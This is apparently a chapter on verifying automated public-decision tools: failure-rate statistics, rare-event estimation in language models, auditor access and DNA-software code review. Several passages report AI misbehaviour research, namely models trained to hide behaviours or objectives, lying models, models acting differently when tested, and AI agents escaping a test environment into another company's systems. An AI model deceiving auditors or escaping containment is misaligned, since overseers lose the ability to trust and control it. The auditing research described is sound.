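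*Stratified sampling* avoids most of this work. The office sorts its claims into groups and draws a set number at random from each, so it can take 300,000 directly from the small group. But if it makes 2 million decisions a year, only 40,000 concern that group, and collecting 300,000 would take seven and a half years. Even if the office checked all 40,000 from one year and found no failures, it could claim only that the group's failure rate was below about 1 in 13,000.

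A stratified sample has a different mix of cases from the real caseload, so the office must correct for that when it calculates an overall rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures an accuracy of 94%. Another who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by each animal's true share.

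Stratification can also concentrate tests where failures are likely. Suppose that the tool can confuse two people only if they share a name and a date of birth, and that 1% of claims involve such a person. Then 3,000 tests on those claims without a failure show a failure rate of at most 0.1% among them, which is 1 in 100,000 of all claims. This takes 297,000 fewer tests than sampling from all claims, but it doesn't test the premise that the other 99% are safe. Someone could confirm that premise for a simple matching rule by reading the code, but for an opaque model it may be little more than a guess.

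### Why very low rates are out of reach

Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and one by Littlewood and Strigini, set out the classic argument that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates. As Zhao and colleagues summarise it, some systems must be so reliable that gaining enough confidence in them would take an infeasible amount of failure-free testing. Under the 3/n rule, showing that an aircraft meets the industry's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single aircraft.

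The argument depends on the arithmetic, so it applies to any system that an examiner can judge only by its test passes and failures. Better test software helps only by running more tests.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the same point about driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. Showing that the cars were 20% safer, while allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. At that lower rate, the fleet would have about 43 fatal accidents over that distance.

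By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless-car company Waymo had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles would be plenty if they were as good as real ones, but they count only to the extent that the simulation reproduces whatever causes accidents on real roads.

Testing can verify less extreme targets. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the protection systems of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant. The targets were at most one failure per 10,000 demands (occasions when the system must act) for the hardwired backup and one per 1,000 for the software-based primary system. Verifying these at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure for the backup and 4,600 for the primary system.

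Many targets a benefits office might set fall in this range. The office could show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 30,000 test cases without a failure, at some expense. It also has an advantage over a car company, because testing on old files harms nobody. The infeasibility argument matters for failures so serious that even a few in a million decisions would be too many.

### What prior evidence buys

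The calculation so far uses only test results, so it requires 300,000 clean cases whether a careful team has checked the tool for years or the tool is new and undocumented. *Bayesian inference* can account for this difference. An assessor first states a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results.

Nobody can really justify a complete distribution, so people choose one that looks plausible or makes the mathematics easy. That choice can largely determine the answer when the data contain no failures, though it hardly matters when they contain plenty.

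Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which doesn't require the assessor to specify a full prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million." The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least support to the claim.

When all tests pass, this worst prior is simple. Call the one-in-a-million goal g and the rate that the assessor wants to rule out p. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at g, so that a good system is no better than the statement promises. It puts the other 10% just above p, where a bad system is hardest to catch. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most p is

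0.9(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [0.9(1 − g)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

As n grows, the term for the bad system shrinks faster and the confidence rises. With g at 1 in a million and p at 1 in 100,000, confidence reaches 95% after about 83,000 clean tests, rather than the classical calculation's 300,000. An assessor who starts only 50% confident needs about 327,000 clean tests, and one who starts 10% confident needs about 571,000.

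Zhao and colleagues applied the same formula to the driving problem. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million clean miles, rather than 275 million, to conclude that they are at least as safe. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

This approach does reduce the number of tests needed, but much of the reduction comes from the prior. An assessor who started at 95% confidence would need no tests, because the formula would already give the required answer. Readers of such a result should therefore first ask where the prior confidence came from.

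Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence in a driverless car's safety could come from a separate safety system that stops the car. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to verify with conventional methods, even if the main driving software is a neural network. A benefits office could similarly use a hand-written rule that blocks any suspension of payments unless the name, date of birth and national identity number all match. Programmers could check that rule line by line. An agency that can only query a vendor's model has much less basis for high prior confidence, so the tool's opacity increases the amount of testing needed.

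The method also cannot support claims below a certain failure rate. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the rate is at most one in a million, no number of failure-free tests will support a claim of one in ten million, because the worst prior consistent with that belief contains no rate that low. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. After 43 fatal accidents, an assessor with the strong prior needs 79 billion miles to support the claim that needed 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

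Zhao and colleagues show that a prior that is the worst case for one claim can be overly optimistic for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for the probability that software will handle the next m cases without any failure. This probability may be more useful to an agency, which could set m to the number of decisions it expects to make next year.

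### Tests that are not independent

The classical and Bayesian calculations so far assume that tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 test claims come from 20 local offices, 50 from each, and the tool fails whenever an office uses an old version of the form. Then the 50 claims from each office either all pass or all fail. The 1,000 claims therefore amount to only 20 independent tests, and if all of them pass, that rules out only failure rates above about 14%. Drawing each claim separately from the whole country would avoid this problem, which is one reason to insist on random selection.

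Salako and Zhao study what happens when an assessor is not sure whether tests are independent. Their model uses the overall failure rate and the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. If that chance is higher than the overall rate, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome as the first. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 cases would then have a probability of just under 0.9999 of passing every test, however many were run.

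They allowed a 5% probability that failures cluster and a 5% probability that failures and successes alternate more than chance would predict. At first this made little difference, and confidence rose with each clean test, but it later levelled off and then fell towards zero. The possibility of alternation had no visible effect, so the whole decline came from the possibility of clustering.

More good results can reduce confidence in a system. A system believed to fail once in 100,000 cases should fail about ten times in a million independent tests. If it never does, it may be far better than anyone thought, or the tests may be unable to reveal its failures. The worst-case assessor gives increasing weight to the second explanation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) mentions two ways this can happen: the test cases are unusually easy,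 or the people or programs checking the answers miss errors.

This second paper also shows that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against clustering. Confidence also does not collapse if the software might have no faults. Under the paper's formula, an assessor who starts out 70% sure that the software is perfect and has a 5% doubt about clustering approaches 93% confidence, so never reaches 95%. This exception helps little with machine learning, because nobody expects machine-learning systems to be perfect.

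These are worst cases, and a real assessor need not believe them, but they are useful as a check. If the conclusion still holds with a 5% doubt about independence, the agency can rely on that conclusion. Otherwise, the agency should examine how it chose the test cases before it runs more.

### Failures that nobody recognises

The 3/n rule bounds only the rate of failures that the checkers notice. If they notice only half, the bound on the true failure rate doubles, and 1,000 clean tests are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%, or 12,000 failures in 2 million decisions. More tests with the same checkers do not correct this. The office would need to estimate how many errors the checkers miss, for example by slipping in claims with known errors.

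Sometimes a system's decision prevents anyone from observing whether it was correct. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either lets a driverless car continue or makes it brake. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, nobody knows whether it would have crashed otherwise. Someone has to use a model to reconstruct that outcome from the recorded data, and the result depends on the model. Public authorities have the same problem when they detain a defendant, since nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended.

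Their main question is about the many logs that record a failure but not whether it was a false positive, such as needless braking, or a false negative, such as a missed danger. As long as there are no failures, the assessor needs the same number of clean cases whether or not the logs make this distinction.

After one failure, knowing its type can greatly change how much more testing is needed. In one example, a monitor makes a mistake after about 900 billion clean decisions, and the assessor wants to know how many more clean decisions would restore 95% confidence. If the log records the type of failure, and the assessor has evidence that each of the two types has some minimum rate, the answer is about 10 trillion. An assessor who ignores the type gets an answer about a thousand times smaller. If the evidence sets a minimum only for the two types combined, no number is enough once the type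 is known, because the assessor could have believed that a good monitor never misses a danger, and a single missed danger contradicts that.

These are again worst-case results, and no benefits office will handle trillions of cases. But recording the type of each error takes little effort. The problem may be worse in public administration, because people whom the tool wrongly cleared of fraud have no reason to appeal, so complaints and appeals mostly reveal false positives.

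### New places and new versions

A test sample represents the cases the agency drew it from. Under Salako and Zhao's strict requirement, each kind of case must have the same chance of appearing in the test as in real use. Weighting can correct a wrong mix of known categories, as with the cats and dogs, but it cannot correct for a category the test left out.

The calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Salako and Muhammad warn that their results hold only between significant changes to the software or its environment. The strict response is to restart the count from zero after each update, which seems wasteful if the new version differs only slightly.

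Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the earlier evidence still counts after a self-driving car's location or software changes. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to meet the target there under the strong prior. The company now wants to use the car in a second city or replace its software. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous after the change, the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more clean miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million more, over twice as many as in the original test.

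The last figure rests on weaker prior evidence than the original 69 million, so it does not mean that the assessor would be better off ignoring the first city, although it seems to. The 69 million relied on strong prior evidence that the car was a hundred times safer than people. For the second city, the assessor has only the weaker belief that the car is probably no worse there. More failure-free miles in the first city cannot rule out the possibility that the car is excellent in one place and bad in the other.

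Vendors may update their products several times a year, which leaves little time to gather this kind of evidence. Even the 30-day comparison period in the GSA clause would allow only a limited test. An office that makes 2 million decisions a year makes about 164,000 in 30 days. If it ran all of them through the new version, and someone checked every answer and found no failures, the result would show a failure rate below about 1 in 55,000. That assumes, among other things, that the system behaves the same way under test as in use.

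### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Each test described so far ends in a pass or a failure. Tests of language models can provide more information, because these models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. One question may produce a dangerous answer once in 50 attempts and another once in a billion. The model will probably pass a single test on either question, but the first is a much greater risk once thousands of people ask something similar.

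In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to forecast failures that a test has not yet produced. They measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it leads to the unwanted behaviour, and then look only at the ten highest values. Averages are of little use because most of the danger lies in a few unusual queries.

In rough outline, the researchers make the forecast by converting each elicitation probability q into the score −ln(−ln q) and plotting it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. In a sample of 1,000 queries, that share is 0.1% for the riskiest query and 1% for the tenth riskiest. According to extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line for many distributions. The researchers extend this line to make a forecast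 for the riskiest query in 10,000 or 100,000.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to make a model explain how to produce the substance. They made forecasts from small samples of the queries and compared them with results from the rest. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

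Over all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Most of these large relative errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. For a safety check, forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries.

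A second experiment is closer to how an agency might use a model. Operators usually give a language model standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the public uses it. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts for different kinds of assistant and forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose an undesirable answer, such as a power-seeking one, to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from its behaviour in an open conversation.

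The method does not require access to the model's internal workings, but most of the experiments used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which a vendor may not provide. Without them, a tester can ask each question many times and count the bad answers. The researchers tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually with 100 answers per question, and the forecasts remained accurate.

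This version requires fewer realistic questions, which may be scarce, but not fewer answers. Asking 1,000 questions 100 times each produces 100,000 answers, as many as asking 100,000 different questions once. The tester therefore still needs an automatic way to recognise a bad answer. The researchers suggest stopping early on questions that look harmless, which would reduce the number of answers.

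The line can also extend only so far. The experiments extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many queries, and they did not cover shifts between the test queries and those in use. Real users may change their questions when their first attempts fail. Unlike the 3/n bound, the forecast depends on the shape of a curve beyond the last data point. An agency could use it to decide that a chatbot is too risky to launch, or where to test more, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that the chatbot is safe.

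### Estimating rare events from inside the model

Other methods try to measure a small probability directly. Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that an unwanted answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples to measure reliably, because almost all of them are harmless answers that add very little information.

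Their method starts many answers to the same question and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies some answers in the sparsely filled, riskier groups and drops some from the crowded, safer ones. It then adjusts the weight each answer carries so that every group's total weight stays the same. For example, if ten copies replace an answer with a weight of 1/1,000, each copy gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimate is the sum of the weights of all the answers that end badly.

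Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, or correct on average over many runs, however the method groups the answers. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. To group the answers well, they use the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while writing), which requires inside access. The method can also group by a score for the text so far, which doesn't require the internal numbers but still requires a service that can continue chosen unfinished answers. In the experiments, the method was more efficient than ordinary sampling on both small and large models. Each estimate applies to one fixed question, so an agency would still have to work out which questions people will ask.

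*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the model always picks its most likely next word and the inputs vary. Parulekar and Liu estimate how often a random input makes the model choose a particular word or word fragment, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They took the correct answers from earlier runs with more than 4 billion random inputs.

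The method breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a large set of the model's internal activations, keeps those closest to producing the target word, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats the process until some produce the word. Multiplying the shares that survived each step gives the estimated probability. Because the method works on internal activations, black-box access is not enough to use it.

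Parulekar and Liu compared their method with three existing ones. Two of these search for inputs that trigger the target word. For the rarest events, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which an agency could easily mistake for proof of safety. The third works on activations and tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method was closer to the truth on average, although some of its estimates were far too low.

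The best method therefore depended on how much each kind of mistake mattered. When overestimates and underestimates mattered about equally, the new method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the other. When underestimates mattered much more, the method that overestimated did better. An agency deciding whether to let a system cut off people's income might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

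These results come from conditions very different from those of a benefits decision. The three models had one, two and four layers, while large commercial models have dozens, and choosing a particular word is a much simpler event than giving a claimant harmful advice.

Conventional fraud-scoring systems normally return the same score for the same claim, so methods that rely on random variation in the answers do not apply. Breaking a rare event into steps could still work, and Webb and colleagues did this for image-recognition networks in 2019. A tester would need a way to change a claim slightly, many times over, and still end up with one that a real person might make, which is harder than altering the pixels of a picture.

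## Outside queries and inside access: what auditors can find

The vendor of the fraud tool might let the benefits office submit claims and read the flags, or it might hand over the model, the training data and its internal test reports. The difference hardly matters for some questions, such as how often the tool flags honest claimants, because the office mainly needs honest claims and a way to submit them. But the office can't learn from queries whether the vendor trained the tool on the files of one unusually suspicious team of investigators.

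### Levels of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access from white-box access, which covers everything inside the model, with several shades of grey in between. They add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for the code, data and documents from a system's development. Each level helps with different claims from the list of five set out at the start:

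| Access | What the auditor gets | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Average accuracy and error rates by group, if the auditor knows the correct answers; rare failures, as far as the number of queries allows |
| Scores | The number behind each flag, or the probability of each word | The same claims at other thresholds; forecasts of rare failures |
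| Model parameters | The model's internal numbers, and the ability to retrain it | Rare failures, through targeted searches; which factors affect a decision |
| Training data, code and records | Past cases, program text, design documents, earlier test results | Whether the data suit the people affected; whether the design uses unlawful grounds |

Auditors at any of these access levels cannot show that people do better with the tool than without it, because the vendor has no data on the office's current process.

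Companies' own staff usually have the deepest access, while outside researchers can often see only outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues add that outsiders sometimes see behaviour in real use that never appeared in the company's controlled tests. For the most advanced models, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes an experimental arrangement that combines full access to a model's internal activity with a detailed breakdown of its training data.

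### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, they may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter in front of it did.

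An auditor who has the model's parameters can search for failures more systematically. The standard method calculates how a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the output, changes the input in the direction that makes a failure more likely, and repeats. This works much better than unguided searching on image-recognition systems. It is harder with text because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, though researchers have found approximations. An auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back.

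Inside access can sometimes provide evidence that a behaviour is absent, which is hard to get from outside. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only try one conversation after another, but one with inside access can train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If that program fails, the chatbot probably is not adapting its answers to the user's politics. A benefits office could run the same check for claimants' ethnic origin. However, the check could miss a signal that a better guessing program would find.

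Most of these methods come from research on images and chatbots. They may add less for a fraud score that takes a few dozen numbers as input, and the training data could matter more. Suppose investigators mostly looked for fraud in one district. The model would learn to give higher scores to people who live there, and a test set drawn from the same files would count many of the frauds it missed elsewhere as correct predictions. Auditors would need the case files to find this problem, because more queries would not reveal it.

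*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. By querying a system, an auditor can observe how it behaves, whatever its design, before it affects anyone. Design documents describe only what the developers meant to build. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, so most of what they say is compatible with this view. The disagreement is about when an auditor needs more than queries, which depends on the claim being assessed.

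### Secrecy, security and cost

Vendors worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or a model that criminals could misuse. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that people have used queries to work out a model's characteristics and extract its training data. Limiting auditors to queries therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

Casper and colleagues describe several compromises. The company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the parameters never leave. This is difficult to do safely, because someone could reconstruct the parameters by combining requests cleverly. The company can also invite auditors to a secure room on its premises. That costs more, but other fields accept the expense. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Under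 either arrangement, auditors could have confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

An on-site review can still be very limited. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

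### What a limited number of queries can certify

In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study how many queries an auditor needs to compare a model's treatment of two groups. Their measure is demographic parity, the difference between the shares of each group that the model flags. The simplest method is to query the model on random people from each group and subtract one share from the other. To be accurate to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, the office needs at most about 770 claims from each group. For one percentage point it needs about 19,200, because halving the margin of error quadruples the number of queries.

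Demographic parity is easier to measure than equal error rates because the auditor doesn't need to know which claims are fraudulent. To compare how often the tool misses fraud in each group, the office would need about 770 known fraudulent claims per group for the same five-point accuracy. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, it would have to investigate about 77,000 randomly chosen claims from each group to find them.

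The estimate also applies only to the model that answered the queries. Suppose a group has 800 claimants, and the office queries 400 of them at random. The tool flags 40, so the office estimates a rate of 10%. The vendor then switches to a model that gives the same answers for those 400 people and flags everyone else. The new model flags 440 of the 800, or 55%, yet it matches every answer in the audit file. An ordinary update could also change the answers for people the office never queried, even if the vendor didn't intend it.

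Yan and Zhang look for sets of queries that prevent such a change. The auditor starts with all the models the vendor could be using and chooses queries until every model that fits the answers has nearly the same gap between groups. The method that needs the fewest queries in the worst case takes too much computation to be practical, so they also provide a randomised method that comes close to that number. Both methods require the auditor to know what type of model the vendor uses.

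If the auditor knows from inside information that the model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, then under favourable conditions, going from five-point to one-point accuracy takes only about one and a half times as many queries, compared with 25 times as many with random sampling. An office that holds a copy of the model can detect a switch even more easily, by comparing the copy with the version in use.

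Some deliberately planted defects are impossible to find with any feasible amount of testing. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Experiments that vary the auditor's access

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access helps by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied what each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and compared the results on three tasks.

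For the first task, the auditors estimated the demographic parity gap of small classification models that the researchers had built. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smaller auditors. Access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which is unsurprising because the gap is a property of the outputs. These results suggest that an office with limited bargaining power should ask for more queries before asking for the parameters, at least if it wants to compare groups.

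The second task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many queries they had. The researchers measured auditors by the probability that they rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the average result to about 0.58, and adding all the internal layers raised it to about 0.69, which is still fairly unreliable. This matters for US agencies because OMB's memo lets them rely on tests that the vendor runs.

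In the third task, auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. Access and data could partly replace each other. An auditor with 3,000 example conversations and no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 conversations and a view of a single layer scored 0.92. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and the single layer scored 0.98. But these auditors had learned from only one kind of lie, which the researchers had instructed the models to tell. On other kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data, and for some kinds more access made the results worse.

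The first two tasks used artificial data with five inputs per case, so the exact figures will not carry over to a benefits tool. The general pattern probably will, which is that auditors can usually check claims about outputs from the outputs alone but need more access to check whether the outputs are genuine.

Auditors may also have to look for a problem that nobody has described to them. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, and a team that could only send queries did not. The result supports the case for inside access but does not show whether the parameters or the training data made the difference.

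Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger comparison and got a different result. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Some of these behaviours, such as inventing citations or deferring too readily to the user, would worry a benefits office. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

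The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% using only black-box access, by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22%. These tools helped somewhat with models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but hardly at all with models that had learned it from examples.

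The two experiments do not necessarily conflict. The successful team in the 2025 experiment had the training data, which the agent in *AuditBench* lacked. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or drew no conclusion from good evidence. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same access. But for an agency that has no one to interpret a model's internal activity, a large and varied set of queries may be the better choice.

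### What opening the code has revealed

The best-documented case of a forced code review in public decisions concerns a forensic DNA program. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for samples that contain DNA from several people, and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the office refused for years to let defence experts review the code, even if a court order required them to keep it confidential. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code.

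FST compares a suspect's DNA with the sample at 15 places in the genome. For each place, it divides the probability of the data if the suspect contributed to the sample by the probability if the suspect did not. It then multiplies the ratios together. A result above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a result below 1 is evidence that they did not.

The experts found a function that removed a place from the calculation if the DNA variants seen there had a combined frequency of at least 97% in any of four population groups. Removing a place has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1, so evidence in a suspect's favour could disappear. The program did not report when it removed a place. The office had added the function after a state commission approved FST, without telling the commission. An official at the office later said the change did not affect the program's methodology.

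*Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports that the judge later lifted the confidentiality order at ProPublica's request. ProPublica published the code, so Matthews and colleagues could run the program with and without the function. The function removed data in 104 of the 439 samples from the office's validation study.

They conclude that the function pushed results towards falsely implicating people but had little effect on the final verdicts. In 28,000 comparisons with people whose DNA was not in the sample, the function created five false matches, each implicating someone the program would not otherwise have implicated. It also removed about as many, and according to the paper's results table, the total was 23 with or without it. An outsider who looked only at the overall error rate would not have noticed the function's effect.

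*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) draws a different lesson from the case. The defence analysts first noticed a problem when they reran a validation sample and got a different result from the published one, and they traced the difference to the function only afterwards. Buckleton and colleagues also list 14 faults in released versions of STRmix, a competing program that they work on. Users or developers noticed three of these during use and found the other eleven by recalculating intermediate results, and nobody found any by reviewing the code.

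Buckleton and colleagues admit that their sample is not random, and they have a commercial reason to play down code review. But one of their examples is hard to dismiss. A fault in EuroForMix, a program whose code anyone can read, changed some results more than a thousandfold. Even after the program's developer pointed them to the right lines, they struggled to see the mistake.

The FST analysts found the anomaly by running the program and its cause by reading the code, so they needed both a working copy and the code. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) also warns that reading code without running it may reveal little about error rates. Some review conditions are therefore nearly useless. Cybergenetics, the company behind the DNA program TrueAllele, wanted a defence expert to review the program's code with only pen and paper, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw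 Clinic (2020). TrueAllele has 170,000 lines of code. Two computer scientists quoted in The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) expected about six flaws per thousand lines, which would be roughly a thousand in all.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, found 24 disputes over access to TrueAllele's code. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them. Defendants had to show why they needed the code, which is difficult without seeing it. One exception was a 2021 New Jersey case in which the defence could point to what experts had found in FST. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had co-written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that it was reliable.

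A code review of a machine-learning system would reveal less, because the system's behavior depends mostly on its parameters. The review could still uncover something like the FST function, such as a missing-data rule that nobody mentioned to the agency.

Records can be just as revealing and are much easier to read. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case about an Idaho tool that set care budgets for disabled people, a court ordered the state to disclose the tool's methods, weights and training data. The plaintiffs also asked for tests of its accuracy and bias, but Cen and colleagues report that the state had never done any.

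Outsiders who have test reports may still be unable to check them. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five validation reports from forensic DNA laboratories. All five could count as meeting the relevant standard, but they left out details outsiders would need to verify their claims.

### Whether explanations fill the gap

An agency that can't open a system might instead ask for an explanation of each decision. One common method is to change parts of the input and check whether the output changes. If the fraud tool stops flagging a claim when the office changes the claimant's address, the address seems to be the reason. Casper and colleagues warn that such methods often fail to identify real causes, and that a developer can rig a system so that a harmful decision gets a harmless-looking explanation. Access to the parameters allows more methods but does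 not make them reliable.

The reasons that language models write for their answers tend not to match how the models reached those answers, according to research reviewed by Casper and colleagues, although such reasons look closer to what the law demands. That research dates from early 2024 or before, so it does not establish how far newer models' stated reasons can be trusted. An agency would need such evidence for the particular model it uses, because people can't tell whether a fluent explanation is true just by reading it.

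The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, such as a short table of points. An explanation of an opaque model is in effect a second, simpler model. Where the two disagree, the explanation is wrong. If they never disagreed, the agency could use the simpler model instead.

A common objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, which matters more for photographs or free text than for benefit claims. An office can measure the difference in accuracy by training both kinds of model on the same past cases and testing them on the same new ones. If the opaque model catches 90% of fraud and the readable one 88%, with equal false positive rates, the office has to decide whether 20 more detections per 1,000 fraudulent claims are worth losing the ability to trace how the model produced each flag.

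A rule can be bad even if people can read it. Arvind Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes an Arkansas program that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". But once someone has identified a rule like that, the patient can contest it.

Salem's main concern is that US law forbids agencies to rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. If an opaque model uses such a factor and the agency follows its advice, the agency has unknowingly relied on that factor too. For human decisions, courts address this problem by checking whether officials followed proper procedures. Salem thinks this works less well for AI because officials, unlike AI systems, swear an oath and have legal protections that encourage them to speak candidly.

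Courts have disagreed about how much a person must be able to check. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing, although the defendant could not see how the program calculated it. The court thought it was enough that he could check the information used to calculate the score and dispute the result. It also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations.

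A year later, a federal court in Texas took a stricter view of a secret program that Houston's school district used to score teachers and dismiss some of them. The teachers' expert had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores, because each one depended on the data of every other teacher. The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. It did not order the vendor to disclose more, reasoning that when a policy like this violates due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

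Putting a person in charge of the final decision does not always solve the problem. Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook, which condenses an applicant's file into a spreadsheet row and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. An officer can check what the row contains but has to open the full file to find out what it leaves out. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that reviewing the text of an AI-drafted legal document likewise cannot reveal what is missing. When a rejected applicant challenged the use of Chinook, the court treated it as a way of displaying information and did not require the department to produce the spreadsheets. The department could not have produced them because it deleted them every day.

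## Laboratory tests: face recognition for police and border agencies

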